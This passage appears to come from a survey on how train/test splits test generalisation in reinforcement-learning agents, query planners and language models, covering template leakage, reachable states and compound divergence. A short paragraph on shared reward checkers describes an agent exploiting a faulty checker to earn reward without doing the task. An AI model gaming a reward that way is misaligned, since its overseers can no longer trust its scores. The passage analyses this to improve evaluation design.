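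Balsa may have had the opposite problem. While training on JOB, it learned to use merge joins less than 10% of the time. Its description of a query lists only the tables and the estimated share of rows that pass the filters, so the network had no information about when a sorted result would be useful. Yang and colleagues report only an overall result for Ext-JOB, so the size of this effect is unknown. Running the same queries without the sorting and grouping would be a simple way to measure it.

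The results for Neo also depend on how the experiment is set up. In *Neo*, the planner trained on JOB and then matched or beat the built-in planners of PostgreSQL and three other database systems on Ext-JOB. When Yang and colleagues built their own version of Neo, it didn't beat PostgreSQL. They had created more indexes, which help a database find rows quickly, and this made PostgreSQL much faster on JOB than in the earlier work. They had also given Neo the same simple description of queries that Balsa uses.

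The original Neo used "row vectors", which are lists of numbers that represent the values in the database. Neo learned them from which values occur together, so the keyword "love" ended up closer to the genre "romance" than to "horror". This let the planner make a reasonable guess about a filter it had not seen before, and it helped considerably on Ext-JOB. But the row vectors came from the film database itself, so Ext-JOB tested Neo on new queries but not on new data.

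### Harder queries on the same tables

*JOB-Complex* introduces a newer query set with a more controlled change. It adapts 30 JOB queries to be more like those in real systems. The new queries use the same tables and similar numbers of joins and filters, but join the tables on different columns. JOB mostly joins tables on numerical keys, such as a film's ID. JOB-Complex also has joins on text and on columns that aren't keys, comparisons between two columns of the same table, and more complicated filters. A designer knows more about this shift than about the one in Ext-JOB, but still can't attribute a failure to just one of the changes.

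The researchers collected about 200 plans per query and measured their running times. They then tested cost models, which estimate how long a plan will take, by having each model choose one plan per query. These models were not reinforcement-learning agents, but agents such as Neo and Balsa also use learned estimates to choose plans. The table shows the total running time of the chosen plans divided by that of the fastest plans collected for each query.

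| Cost model | JOB | JOB-Complex |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 1.99 | 11.13 |
| ZeroShot (learned) | 2.39 | 9.68 |

The best learned models, T3 and FlatVector, did slightly better than ZeroShot on JOB-Complex, at about 8.

Relative to the fastest plans, ZeroShot's plans were about four times worse on JOB-Complex than on JOB. A comparison with PostgreSQL alone would hide this decline because PostgreSQL's plans got worse still. ZeroShot's plans took 20% longer than PostgreSQL's on JOB but 13% less time on JOB-Complex. Comparison with a reference agent can show that a test set is harder, but a designer also needs to know how good the best possible solution is.

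ZeroShot's median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.58 on JOB and 1.60 on JOB-Complex, so this measure would not have revealed the problem either. The median covers all the plans, whereas the total running time depends only on the plan the model chooses for each query.

### A separate benchmark for the same skill

Researchers can test language models in a similar way by training them on some benchmarks for a skill and testing them on another. Sarangi and Salam (2025) did this in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. In a typical test story, someone moves an object while another person is out of the room, and the model has to say where the absent person thinks the object is.

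They used reinforcement learning to train seven Qwen2.5-7B models, one on each combination of three benchmarks: HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Each episode was a single answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format. They used a fourth benchmark, OpenToM, only for testing. The table shows accuracy in percent. Each of the first three rows includes only the models trained on that row's benchmark, and the last row includes all seven.

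| Test | What is new | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM, main questions | the instances | 27.0 | 91.0–93.0 |
| HiToM, fourth-order questions | the depth of reasoning | 34.2 | 78.3–94.2 |
| FANToM, list questions | the form of the answer | 43.0 | 40.9–44.0 |
| OpenToM | the whole benchmark | 59.2 | 56.9–61.8 |

Training made almost no difference on OpenToM. With about 600 test questions, each score has a standard error of two percentage points, so even the best result, 61.8%, could be due to chance rather than training.

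Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned to exploit patterns in HiToM's stories, which all come from templates. The training questions stopped at the third order, yet the model scored 94.2% on fourth-order questions, which ask what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks. That score alone would suggest that the model had generalised well, but it scored only 73.3% on first-order questions. These should be the easiest, and the untrained model did score higher on them than on fourth-order questions. Sarangi and Salam don't identify the patterns, but reliance on them would explain why the gains disappeared on stories from another source.

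OpenToM differs from the training benchmarks in several ways, including its style of story and its questions, so its score alone doesn't show what the models failed to learn. The list questions in FANToM are more informative because they use the same kind of conversation as the main questions but require a different form of answer. They ask for a list of everyone who knows a fact or could answer a question, while the main questions have only two possible answers. The models did no better on the list questions than before training. The skill therefore didn't carry over to another benchmark, and a new form of answer was enough to make it fail. A designer who can run both kinds of test can use a separate benchmark for the larger shift and smaller, controlled changes to look for the cause of a failure.

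### Training in one environment and testing in another

Moving an agent to a different environment changes even more, often including the actions it can take. The full results from Xi and colleagues show how much the effect of training can vary between environments. Besides WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, they used SearchQA, which involves answering questions with a search engine, and TextCraft, a game about making items from ingredients. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores in all five, before training and after training in one of them:

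| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

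On average, training in one environment raised the scores in the other four by 3.44 points, but the effect varied widely. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.48 points but lowered the ALFWorld score by 9.81. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score by almost two-thirds, from 28.59 to 10.25.

Training in SearchQA improved performance in WebShop, plausibly because both environments require searching. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details.

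The drop in the WebShop score after BabyAI training is harder to explain. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list. But TextCraft and ALFWorld don't provide a list either, and the agent improved slightly in both. The same training also raised the WebShop score of a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, from 15.30 to 28.36. The larger model's drop doesn't seem to be due to chance, because its WebShop score also fell, from 38.30 to 23.0, when it trained in BabyAI after TextCraft. Repeating the BabyAI training without the list of actions would test the explanation.

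Small gains in other environments are also difficult to interpret. The BabyAI score rose by 6 to 13 points whichever other environment the agent trained in. The agent may have learned something useful about planning, or only better general habits. Che and colleagues, for instance, found that even random rewards made a web agent repeat itself less.

### Which training environments transfer best

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* examines what makes training in one environment useful in others. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and ScienceWorld (a simulator of school science tasks). For ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, the researchers tried two alternative ways of preparing the model before training. They used only one for ScienceWorld, where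 the other left the model with almost no successes to learn from.

With the preparation that worked for all four environments, all 12 scores in untrained environments fell during reinforcement learning, so the ranking below shows which training lowered them least. State length is the average number of characters in an observation, and attempt length is the average number of steps, with failed attempts counted as 50 steps.

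| Training environment | Rank | State length | Attempt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 1 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 2 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two best environments combine long observations with long attempts, while WebShop has short attempts and ALFWorld has short observations. Realism mattered less. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but the agent trained in Sokoban solved 13.0% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 10.0% for the agent trained in ALFWorld.

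Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* calls this evidence indicative. Attempt length mainly separates WebShop from the other three environments, whose attempt lengths differ by only two steps. Many other differences between the environments could produce the same ranking.

The researchers therefore added irrelevant text, such as a shopping page on a monitor in an ALFWorld room, to the observations in half the training attempts. They kept the tasks, actions and rewards the same. They did this for ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban with both preparations, and the average score in the other environments rose in all six cases. After WebShop training, for example, the ALFWorld success rate was 25.8% with the extra text and 17.0% without it. Some individual scores fell, including two of the four in Sokoban. This experiment is better evidence than the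 ranking that the content of observations affects transfer. However, because the added text was irrelevant, the agents may have benefited from learning to ignore distractions rather than from processing more information.

The preparation also affected the results, because the model had already been trained on some of the "unseen" environments. One preparation was a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other included fine-tuning on attempts from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. After training in Sokoban, the WebShop success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.0% with the first preparation, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with the second. A low score in another environment can therefore result from the agent forgetting earlier skills, as well as from its new skills failing to transfer.

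## How shared parts weaken a split

A task can be new as a whole even though the agent has practised every part of it. A part that can recur in other tasks is a sub-structure, such as a join between two tables, a route through a website's menus or a position in a maze. Many agents learn how good these parts are, as well as complete solutions, so they can often solve a new task by rearranging familiar parts. This ability is useful, but the shared parts are leakage when a designer presents the score as evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar structure.

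### Learning values for partial plans

Query planners show the mechanism most clearly. *Learning to Optimize Join Queries With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnan, Yang et al., 2018) gives the example of a query that joins tables of employees, positions and salaries. Joining positions with salaries has a cost of 90, and adding employees brings the total to 140. Joining employees with positions has a cost of 100, but adding salaries brings the total to just 110. A planner that always picks the next join with the lowest cost therefore ends up with the worse of these two plans.

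Their planner, DQ, avoids this by learning a value for each possible join:

Q(G, c) = J(c) + min Q(G′, c′)

G is the query with the tables the planner has joined so far, c is the next join, and J(c) is its cost. G′ is the query after that join, and the minimum is over all joins c′ that could follow. In the example, joining employees and positions first has a value of 100 + 10 = 110.

DQ learns these values from a traditional planner, which finds the best way to join each pair of tables, then each group of three, and so on. Each of these smaller plans becomes training data, so one query with 18 tables can yield up to 600,000 examples.

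The planner Balsa also learns from parts of plans. Its network takes a query and a partial plan, and predicts how long the whole query will take if the planner finishes the plan well. After Balsa runs a plan, it stores one example for every partial plan inside it. Suppose a query that started by joining tables A and B ran in 1 second when C came next and 100 seconds when D came next. Balsa gives that first join a value of 1 second, because that is the fastest the query ran after starting with it.

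While Balsa is still training on cost estimates, it also treats each part of a training query as a separate query. Yang and colleagues obtained 516,000 examples this way from one set of 94 JOB training queries, although they skipped queries with 12 or more tables. An agent that trains on a large query therefore also trains on many smaller ones.

### Counting the shared joins

Suppose a planner trains on two queries about the film database, each with a chain of two joins:

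- company_name – movie_companies – title
- title – movie_keyword – keyword

The first finds the films made by certain companies, and the second finds the films with certain keywords. The test query asks for films that meet both conditions, so it joins all five tables in one chain:

company_name – movie_companies – title – movie_keyword – keyword

The table counts the connected parts of the test query and how many of them occur in training.

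| Size of part | Parts in the test query | Parts that occur in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tables (one join) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 tables | 3 | 2 |
| 4 tables | 2 | 0 |
| 5 tables (the whole query) | 1 | 0 |

The template is new, but each of its joins appears in training. The three-table part missing from training is movie_companies – title – movie_keyword, where the two training chains meet. A planner could build the company and keyword halves of the plan as it did in training, then connect them.

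The planner still has to choose whether to start from the companies or the keywords, which depends on which filter leaves fewer films. Neither training query offered that choice. The values also depend on the whole query. Balsa's description of a query has one number per table, which is zero if the query doesn't use the table. In this example, at most three of those numbers are above zero in training, while five are in the test. The network therefore can't reuse the old values directly, but it can already estimate fairly well which small joins are fast.

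The count also depends on what we treat as a join. Template 2 of JOB has exactly these five tables, but its queries include an extra condition that links movie_companies directly to movie_keyword, because both refer to the same film. This creates a loop, and Krishnan and colleagues note that almost all JOB queries contain loops. If we count the extra condition as a join, the two training chains cover four of the five joins, two of the five three-table parts and none of the three four-table parts. The overlap looks smaller, although the condition doesn't change which films the query finds.

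Templates overlap much more in the real benchmark than in this example. Every JOB query uses the title table, so most templates are different selections of tables around it. In the public query text, 12 other templates contain all five tables of template 2, joined in the same way. If a designer holds out template 2, most or all of those 12 will usually be in the training set.

The same is true of the template split that Yang and colleagues used for Balsa, where the test set consisted of templates 6, 16, 17 and 19. Template 24, in the training set, contains every join in all four. Balsa's good result on that split therefore shows that it could plan new selections of familiar joins with new filters, but the test included no unfamiliar joins.

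Later readers sometimes claim more for template splits than the researchers who promoted them did. Lehmann and colleagues designed their split to stop leakage between variants of the same template, and Sulimov and colleagues write only that a template split "aims to reduce" leakage through shared structure. Neither claim covers joins that different templates have in common.

### How much familiar joins help

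High overlap doesn't prove that an agent relies on the shared parts. Krishnan and colleagues provide better evidence by changing which queries DQ trained on. The costs in the table are estimates from a cost model, divided by the cost of the best possible plan, so 1 is perfect.

| Training queries | Test queries | Average relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80 JOB queries chosen at random | the other 33 | 1.32 |
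| The 82 JOB queries with up to 9 tables | the 31 larger ones | 1.61 |
| The 72 JOB queries with up to 8 tables | the 41 larger ones | 9.95 |
| 80 random queries on the same database | JOB | 4.16 |

In the last row, DQ trained on random joins and filters and on no JOB queries. Its plans still had a far lower average relative cost than those of QuickPick-1000, which picks the best of 1,000 random plans and averaged 23.87. This advantage could only have come from what the random queries shared with JOB, mainly the tables and the joins between them. The random queries also had different filters, so templates alone don't explain the remaining difference between 4.16 and 1.32.

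The second and third rows show that learning from parts helps but has limits. After training on queries with up to nine tables, DQ planned larger ones almost as well as it did under the random split. When Krishnan and colleagues also removed the ten nine-table queries from training, the average cost rose sixfold. They conclude that DQ learns "local structures", meaning good ways to join small groups of tables, and that it does badly when training doesn't cover the groups it needs. This explanation is plausible, but the ten queries also moved into the test set, and a few very bad plans can raise the average a lot.

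Which parts count as shared also depends on what the agent observes. Lehmann and colleagues point out that the planner Bao gets row counts but no table names, so two tables with the same row count can look identical to it. Bao therefore can't recognise a join by its tables, but it can recognise a familiar pattern of row counts, even in a query on tables it has never used. Counting shared joins would overestimate the overlap for Bao in some cases and miss it in others.

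### Rearranging familiar steps on a website

The admin site works in much the same way. Suppose the designer holds out "sort customers" and trains the agent on the other three templates. The agent has practised every step that the new task requires:

| Step | Practised in |
|---|---|
| Open the customers page | Filter customers |
| Find the joining date | Filter customers |
| Use the sort control | Sort orders |
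| Open the first row after the given date | Sort orders |

The agent has seen the sort control and the customers page in training, but has never used the control on that page, so only the combination is new. If the control looks the same there as on the page where the agent learned to use it, an agent that has learned to follow the words "sort" and "customers" separately should have little trouble.

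This split can still catch an agent that has learned only which parts usually occur together. In training, every task on the customers page is a filtering task. An agent can earn full reward by always using the filter on that page, without reading which action the instruction asks for, and it will then fail when a test instruction tells it to sort. Familiar parts make the test easier only for an agent that has learned what each part does.

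### Test states that the agent can reach in training

In reinforcement learning, training and test can also overlap because the agent moves around during training and may visit the states in which a test begins. This kind of overlap doesn't occur when a model learns from a fixed list of questions and answers.

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) calls a state reachable if some sequence of actions can lead to it from the start of a training task. The paper assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about the task, so each context corresponds to a starting state. Reachable generalisation means performing well on new contexts that start in reachable states, and unreachable generalisation means performing well on contexts that start in any other state.

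The experiments use a small grid divided into four rooms, where the agent must walk to a goal. A context consists of the positions of the doorways and the goal, and the agent's starting position and direction. The agent can walk and turn, but it can't move a doorway or the goal. It could therefore have reached a test context's starting state during training if a training context had the same doorways and goal, but not if the doorways were different.

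No action leads out of the set of reachable states, so in a reachable test the agent could have practised every state it encounters, even though no test context occurs in the training set. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) note in *Explore-Go* that "generalisation" may not be the right word here, because an agent that had memorised the right action for every reachable state would get the best possible test score.

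How much of a test the agent could have practised is separate from distribution shift. In these experiments, both test sets come from the same distribution as the training contexts, but the agent could have practised more of one than the other.

### What more exploration changes

In the 2023 experiments, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 40 starting states. They made 40 reachable test states by changing only the agent's position and direction, and 40 unreachable ones by also giving the grid new doorways. The agents began with random actions and gradually switched to their learned policy, some within 50,000 steps and others over the full 500,000. They kept all their experience in memory, so those that explored for longer had more varied data to learn from.

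Longer exploration hardly changed the agents' performance on their training tasks, but it increased the share of reachable states in which they chose the best action and raised their scores on both test sets. They did better on the reachable test because they had practised more of the states in it. Their improvement on the unreachable test needs another explanation, since no amount of exploration could have taken them to those states.

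*Explore-Go* gives a simple example. An agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. There are four training contexts, each with a different arm and a different background colour. If the agent always takes the shortest route, each colour goes with exactly one action, for example blue with "down". The agent can solve all four tasks using only the colour, and it may not choose the right action when the background is white.

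The ends of the arms are also connected, so an agent that explores can visit the other arms without the background changing. It then needs all four actions on a blue background and can no longer choose between them by colour. An ordinary agent often failed in tests with a white background, which is unreachable because no action changes the colour. An agent trained with the Explore-Go method did significantly better.

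Explore-Go begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then treats the state it has reached as the start of the task and learns only from what follows. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts in the four-room grid. Explore-Go improved test scores with two learning algorithms, even though its agents learned from fewer steps than ordinary agents. It also helped in a labyrinth from the game engine ViZDoom, where the agent has only a first-person view.

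Visiting more states isn't enough by itself. In the same grid, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues compared Explore-Go with a method that keeps exploring throughout training. That method tried a larger share of the possible states and actions, but it estimated their values less accurately and did worse on the unreachable test. They think an agent can learn new false patterns from wrong values, though they acknowledge their experiments don't fully isolate this effect.

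Results on more complicated games are mixed. In the first tests of Explore-Go on Procgen, test scores showed no clear difference in 11 of the 16 games, were perhaps better in three and perhaps worse in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that the exploration phase often failed to reach interesting new states. So far, the strongest evidence comes from small grids and from tasks where the agent must reach a particular place or position.

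Designers should report results on reachable and unreachable tests separately, because a high score on a reachable test may only show that the agent explored its training tasks thoroughly. To score well on an unreachable test, the agent must apply what it learned to states it could not have visited during training.

On a website, whether a test counts as reachable depends on whether the state includes the instruction. While working on "sort orders", an agent could open the customers page and sort it, so it can reach every screen that "sort customers" requires. But it can't change its instruction, just as the agent on the cross can't change the background colour. If the state includes the instruction, nearly every test with a new instruction is therefore unreachable, even if the agent has already visited all the screens. It is more informative to say which screens the agent could reach in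 training and whether it ever had a reason to use them.

### Other things that tasks share

Joins and states are relatively easy to count. Other shared parts are easier to overlook because they belong to the environment or the scoring system, and a designer may not think of them as part of the task at all:

- Screens. An agent that has learned where WebShop shows the price and the "buy" button can use that knowledge for any product.
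- Tools. If every task uses the same search function, the agent may learn how to word a search for that function. This helps on new tasks, but it may not help with a different search engine.
- Answer formats. An agent's gains may be limited to one form of answer, as with the two-option questions in Sarangi and Salam's experiments.
- Reward checkers. Suppose the shop's checker looks only at which record is open when the agent stops. An agent could then ignore the sort control, scroll through the list and still earn the reward. If the held-out template has the same checker, it will reward the same shortcut.

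A shared checker is probably the most troublesome of the four shared parts. From the other three, the agent at least learns something about how the site or the tools work. If the checker is faulty, the agent can learn to earn a reward without doing the task, and its test score will rise along with its training score. Holding out more templates won't reveal this, so someone has to check separately whether the agent did what the instruction asked.

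### Why a test should share some parts

A good test still shares some parts with training. If a test is made of unknown parts, the agent has no way to know what they are, so the test may measure only this missing vocabulary.

DQ would fail on a table missing from its training queries because its network has a separate input for every column in the database, and that input is zero whenever a query doesn't use the column's table. During training, a connection in the network changes in proportion to the input it carries. If a table never occurs in the training queries, its inputs are always zero, so the connections attached to them keep their random starting values. When the table first appears in a test, those random values affect the plan. Since this failure would be certain before the test began, it wouldn't show how well DQ combines the joins it knows.

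DQ's learning curve fits this explanation. Krishnan and colleagues found that DQ needed about 30 training queries to match QuickPick-1000, which was roughly when every table had appeared at least once. It needed 60 to 80 to compete with the better planners.

In a similar case from the web experiments, Lee and colleagues' page-rewriting module left out the filter control because no training task had needed it. That result is a useful warning to anyone who plans to use the module on new kinds of task, but it would have been an unfair test of whether the module could combine familiar operations in new ways.

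Whether something in a test task is unknown depends on the agent as well as the training tasks. DQ can't interpret a new table, but Bao can still use its row count. A small network that starts from random weights has no way to tell what a held-out "Filter" button does, while a language model's training text probably described thousands of them. Holding out the same control can therefore be a reasonable test of one agent even if another lacks the vocabulary to interpret it.

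To test new combinations, the agent should have practised each part often enough to know it, and the test should combine those parts in ways that are rare or absent in training. The four-template shop site can do this for only one combination at a time. With a larger collection, a designer can keep the parts about equally common in training and test while choosing how much the combinations differ. Compound divergence measures that difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

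## Building splits that keep the parts familiar and change the combinations

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) introduced compound divergence for a supervised task, translating questions into database queries. They call the basic elements of a task atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. Suppose a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". "Who produced Inception?" then combines familiar atoms into a new compound. In their view, a good test of combination has almost the same mix of atoms as the training set but a very different mix of compounds.

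### Atom and compound divergence

The same formula gives both divergences:

D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

The sum runs over all atoms or over all compounds. For each one, p is its share of the training set and q is its share of the test set. If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 and D is 0. If they have nothing in common, every term is 0 and D is 1.

Keysers and colleagues wanted atom frequencies to match closely, so they set α to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the training and test sets alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1. Raising a number to the power 0.1 brings it close to 1 unless it is very small. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.93 and 0.01 becomes 0.63, but 0 stays 0. For compounds, then, whether a combination occurs in training matters much more than how often it occurs.

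On the shop's admin site, the atoms are the two operations and the two pages, and the compounds are the four pairings. Here are two ways to divide them:

| Pairing | Split A, training | Split A, test | Split B, training | Split B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort orders | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sort customers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Filter orders | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Filter customers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

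In both splits, all four atoms are equally common in training and test, so atom divergence is 0. Compound divergence is 1 for split A but only about 0.07 for split B (0.2 if α were 0.5), even though B's test pairings are four times as common in test as in training. A little exposure to the test combinations during training removes most of the measured shift, so a designer who wants high compound divergence has to keep them almost entirely out of training.

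An agent that starts from random weights could pass Split A's test only by luck, even though the split looks ideal by these numbers. In training, "sort" always comes with "orders" and "filter" always comes with "customers", so the agent can't learn which word refers to the page and which to the control. Holding out only "sort customers" solves this, because the agent also trains on "filter orders". But atom divergence then rises to 0.42, because the test consists entirely of "sort" and "customers", the two rarer atoms in training.

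A slightly larger site can avoid both problems. Three operations and three pages give nine pairings. The designer can hold out three that together use each operation and each page once, and train on the other six. Atom divergence is then 0 and compound divergence is 1, and each operation appears in training with two different pages.

### Searching for a split

Real collections have too many combinations to divide by hand. Keysers and colleagues used 443 rules to build CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. The rules are the atoms, and the compounds are groups of linked rules within a question. Small groups often occur only inside the same larger group, so they gave such small groups less weight to avoid counting one combination several times.

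Their search starts with empty training and test sets and adds questions to them in turn. At each step, it adds the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. Sometimes it removes a question, which keeps an early choice from limiting the final split. It also makes some choices at random, so repeated runs give different splits. The researchers kept atom divergence at 0.02 or below and made compound divergence as high as possible. They used only half of the collection, with about 96,000 questions for training, so the search could leave out questions that didn't fit.

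This method needs the rules that generated each question, and questions written by people have no such rules. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, therefore took atoms and compounds from the correct query alone. In a query for the longest river, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. The researchers also replaced the limit on atom divergence with a looser condition, that every atom must occur at least once in training. Their search starts with a random split and swaps questions between the two sides until it meets this condition. It then swaps pairs of questions when doing so raises compound divergence without breaking the condition, until it finds no more such pairs.

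The table shows the compound divergence of each split. SCAN is a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", GeoQuery has questions about US geography, and Spider has questions about many databases. The last two rows use Shaw and colleagues' definition of a compound, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two.

| Collection | Random split | Template split | Split by length | Search for high divergence |
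|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.69–0.71 |
| SCAN | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.73–0.74 |
| GeoQuery | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Spider | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

By this measure, a template split of CFQ is almost the same as a random one. CFQ has 34,921 query patterns, so if a designer holds out some of them, nearly every smaller combination they contain still occurs in the others. The same kind of overlap lets a query planner train on the joins of a held-out template, but on CFQ the overlap has been measured.

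### How well compound divergence predicts accuracy

Keysers and colleagues trained three standard neural networks on CFQ. On a random split, the networks answered 97% to 99% of the test questions correctly. On the splits with the highest compound divergence, which had the same amount of training data, they answered 15% to 19% correctly.

The researchers also made splits with compound divergences between these extremes, in steps of 0.1. Across all their splits, compound divergence explained most of the variation in accuracy (R² of 0.81 to 0.88, depending on the network). The difference in length between training and test examples explained much less (R² of 0.11 to 0.22). This comparison somewhat favours compound divergence, because the researchers varied it deliberately over its whole range and mostly let length vary by accident. Length clearly has its own effect. When they trained on the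 shorter queries and tested on the longer ones, accuracy was lower than that split's compound divergence of 0.18 would predict.

The pattern is less tidy with questions written by people. Shaw and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Base, a small pretrained language model, on several splits of GeoQuery and Spider:

| Split | GeoQuery accuracy (%) | Spider accuracy (%) | Spider test questions with an unseen atom (%) |
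|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1 | 82.0 | 6.2 |
| Template | 87.0 | 59.2 | 30.3 |
| By length | 39.1 | 49.0 | 27.4 |
| Search for high divergence | 54.3 | 60.9 | 0 |

On GeoQuery, the split produced by the search was much harder than the template split. On Spider, the two were about equally hard, although the search split had more than twice the compound divergence. This is partly because some test questions in Spider's template split contain atoms unseen in training. T5-Base answered 53.9% of those questions correctly and 61.6% of the rest. But 61.6% is barely higher than the 60.9% it scored on the search split, so something besides unseen atoms and compound divergence probably makes the template split hard.

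A single appearance in training doesn't make an atom familiar either. On the high-divergence split of GeoQuery, T5-Base got 201 questions wrong, and 53% of these needed an atom that occurred in only one training example. Some errors that look like failures to combine atoms may therefore come from poorly learned atoms. A designer could reduce this problem by requiring every atom to occur at least, say, ten times in training, though a small collection might not have enough questions.

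### How newer models score

Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem at first. On SCAN's high-divergence splits, T5-Base scored 15.4% and the 3-billion-parameter version scored 11.6%. A system that worked out grammar rules from the training examples scored 100%, so the training set contained enough information to solve the test.

More recent language models do far better on CFQ. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the three original high-divergence splits. After supervised training, the models averaged 81.1% and 78.7%. Reinforcement learning with partial credit for the right elements and the right structure raised these averages to 83.9% and 80.8%. Both models are small by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

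The three splits have nearly equal compound divergences, between 0.69 and 0.71. Yet after supervised training, Llama scored 91.0% on one, 74.9% on another and 77.4% on the third. Compound divergence once predicted accuracy well, but it doesn't explain this 16-point range. Pretraining is one possible reason, since the formula counts only the combinations in CFQ's training set, while pretraining exposes a model to many others in text and code.

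Reinforcement learning was unstable from the start because correct answers were so rare, so Fu and Liu first trained the models to imitate correct answers to the training questions. Each episode was a single written answer, which is still quite different from a task where an agent acts step by step.

### Practising skills separately

Several experiments have tested whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to combine skills, though they don't report compound divergence. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that each need one of two skills, then tested it on problems that need both. Accuracy on the single-skill problems improved a lot, in one case rising from 13% by nearly 70 points on problems about rotated polygons. On the combined problems, most gains were only around six points, and some were zero.

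The largest gains on combined problems were 7.5 and 15 points. These gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the two training skills with a similar one, and often disappeared when they replaced both. So practice on the relevant skills did help in those cases.

Some of the combined problems seem to need more than the two practised skills. In one published example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that found all the real roots of both polynomials would find none in common. A model could therefore fail this problem even if it can combine the skills it practised.

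Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used a task with clearer parts. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B learned what each function does by imitating correct worked answers. The researchers then divided the functions into two groups. In the second stage, the model practised only with functions from one group. The test used nested functions from the other group, where one function's output becomes the next one's input. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

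| Second-stage training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%, but helped little when it had to nest them. After practising on nested pairs, the model could nest functions that it had never practised nesting, and could handle three at a time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that *OMEGA* found so little improvement because its training never rewarded the model for combining anything.

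Their split also shows that atom divergence depends on which training a designer counts. The test functions never occur in the second stage, so atom divergence is 1 when measured against that stage alone. But the model had learned all 25 functions in the first stage and could not have solved the test problems without that knowledge. Yuan and colleagues also tested the model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with arithmetic. Practice at nesting string functions raised its accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only if it had first learned the basic skills of Countdown.

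### Why separate practice may not be enough

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difference with data structures such as lists and search trees. A model trained on single insertions and deletions improved at those but hardly at sequences of them. Another model, trained on sequences, improved at sequences and did about as well as the first on single operations.

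Extra practice can't be the whole explanation, although the second model may have had more of it because each sequence contains several operations. In a harder task that required merging the results of separate calculations, all the models got single operations right nearly every time, but the model that had practised only single operations still fell to almost zero on the complete task.

He and colleagues explain the difference with an upper bound:

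probability of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations in the practice examples. For each situation that can arise in a correct attempt, we divide the average number of times it arises per attempt by its share of the practice examples. C is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the error rate is 1% and a task has ten steps. If practice has the same mix of situations as the task, C is 10 and the model fails at most 10% of the time. If one situation arises once in every attempt but makes up 1% of practice, C is at least 100, so the bound on the failure rate is at least 100% and guarantees nothing.

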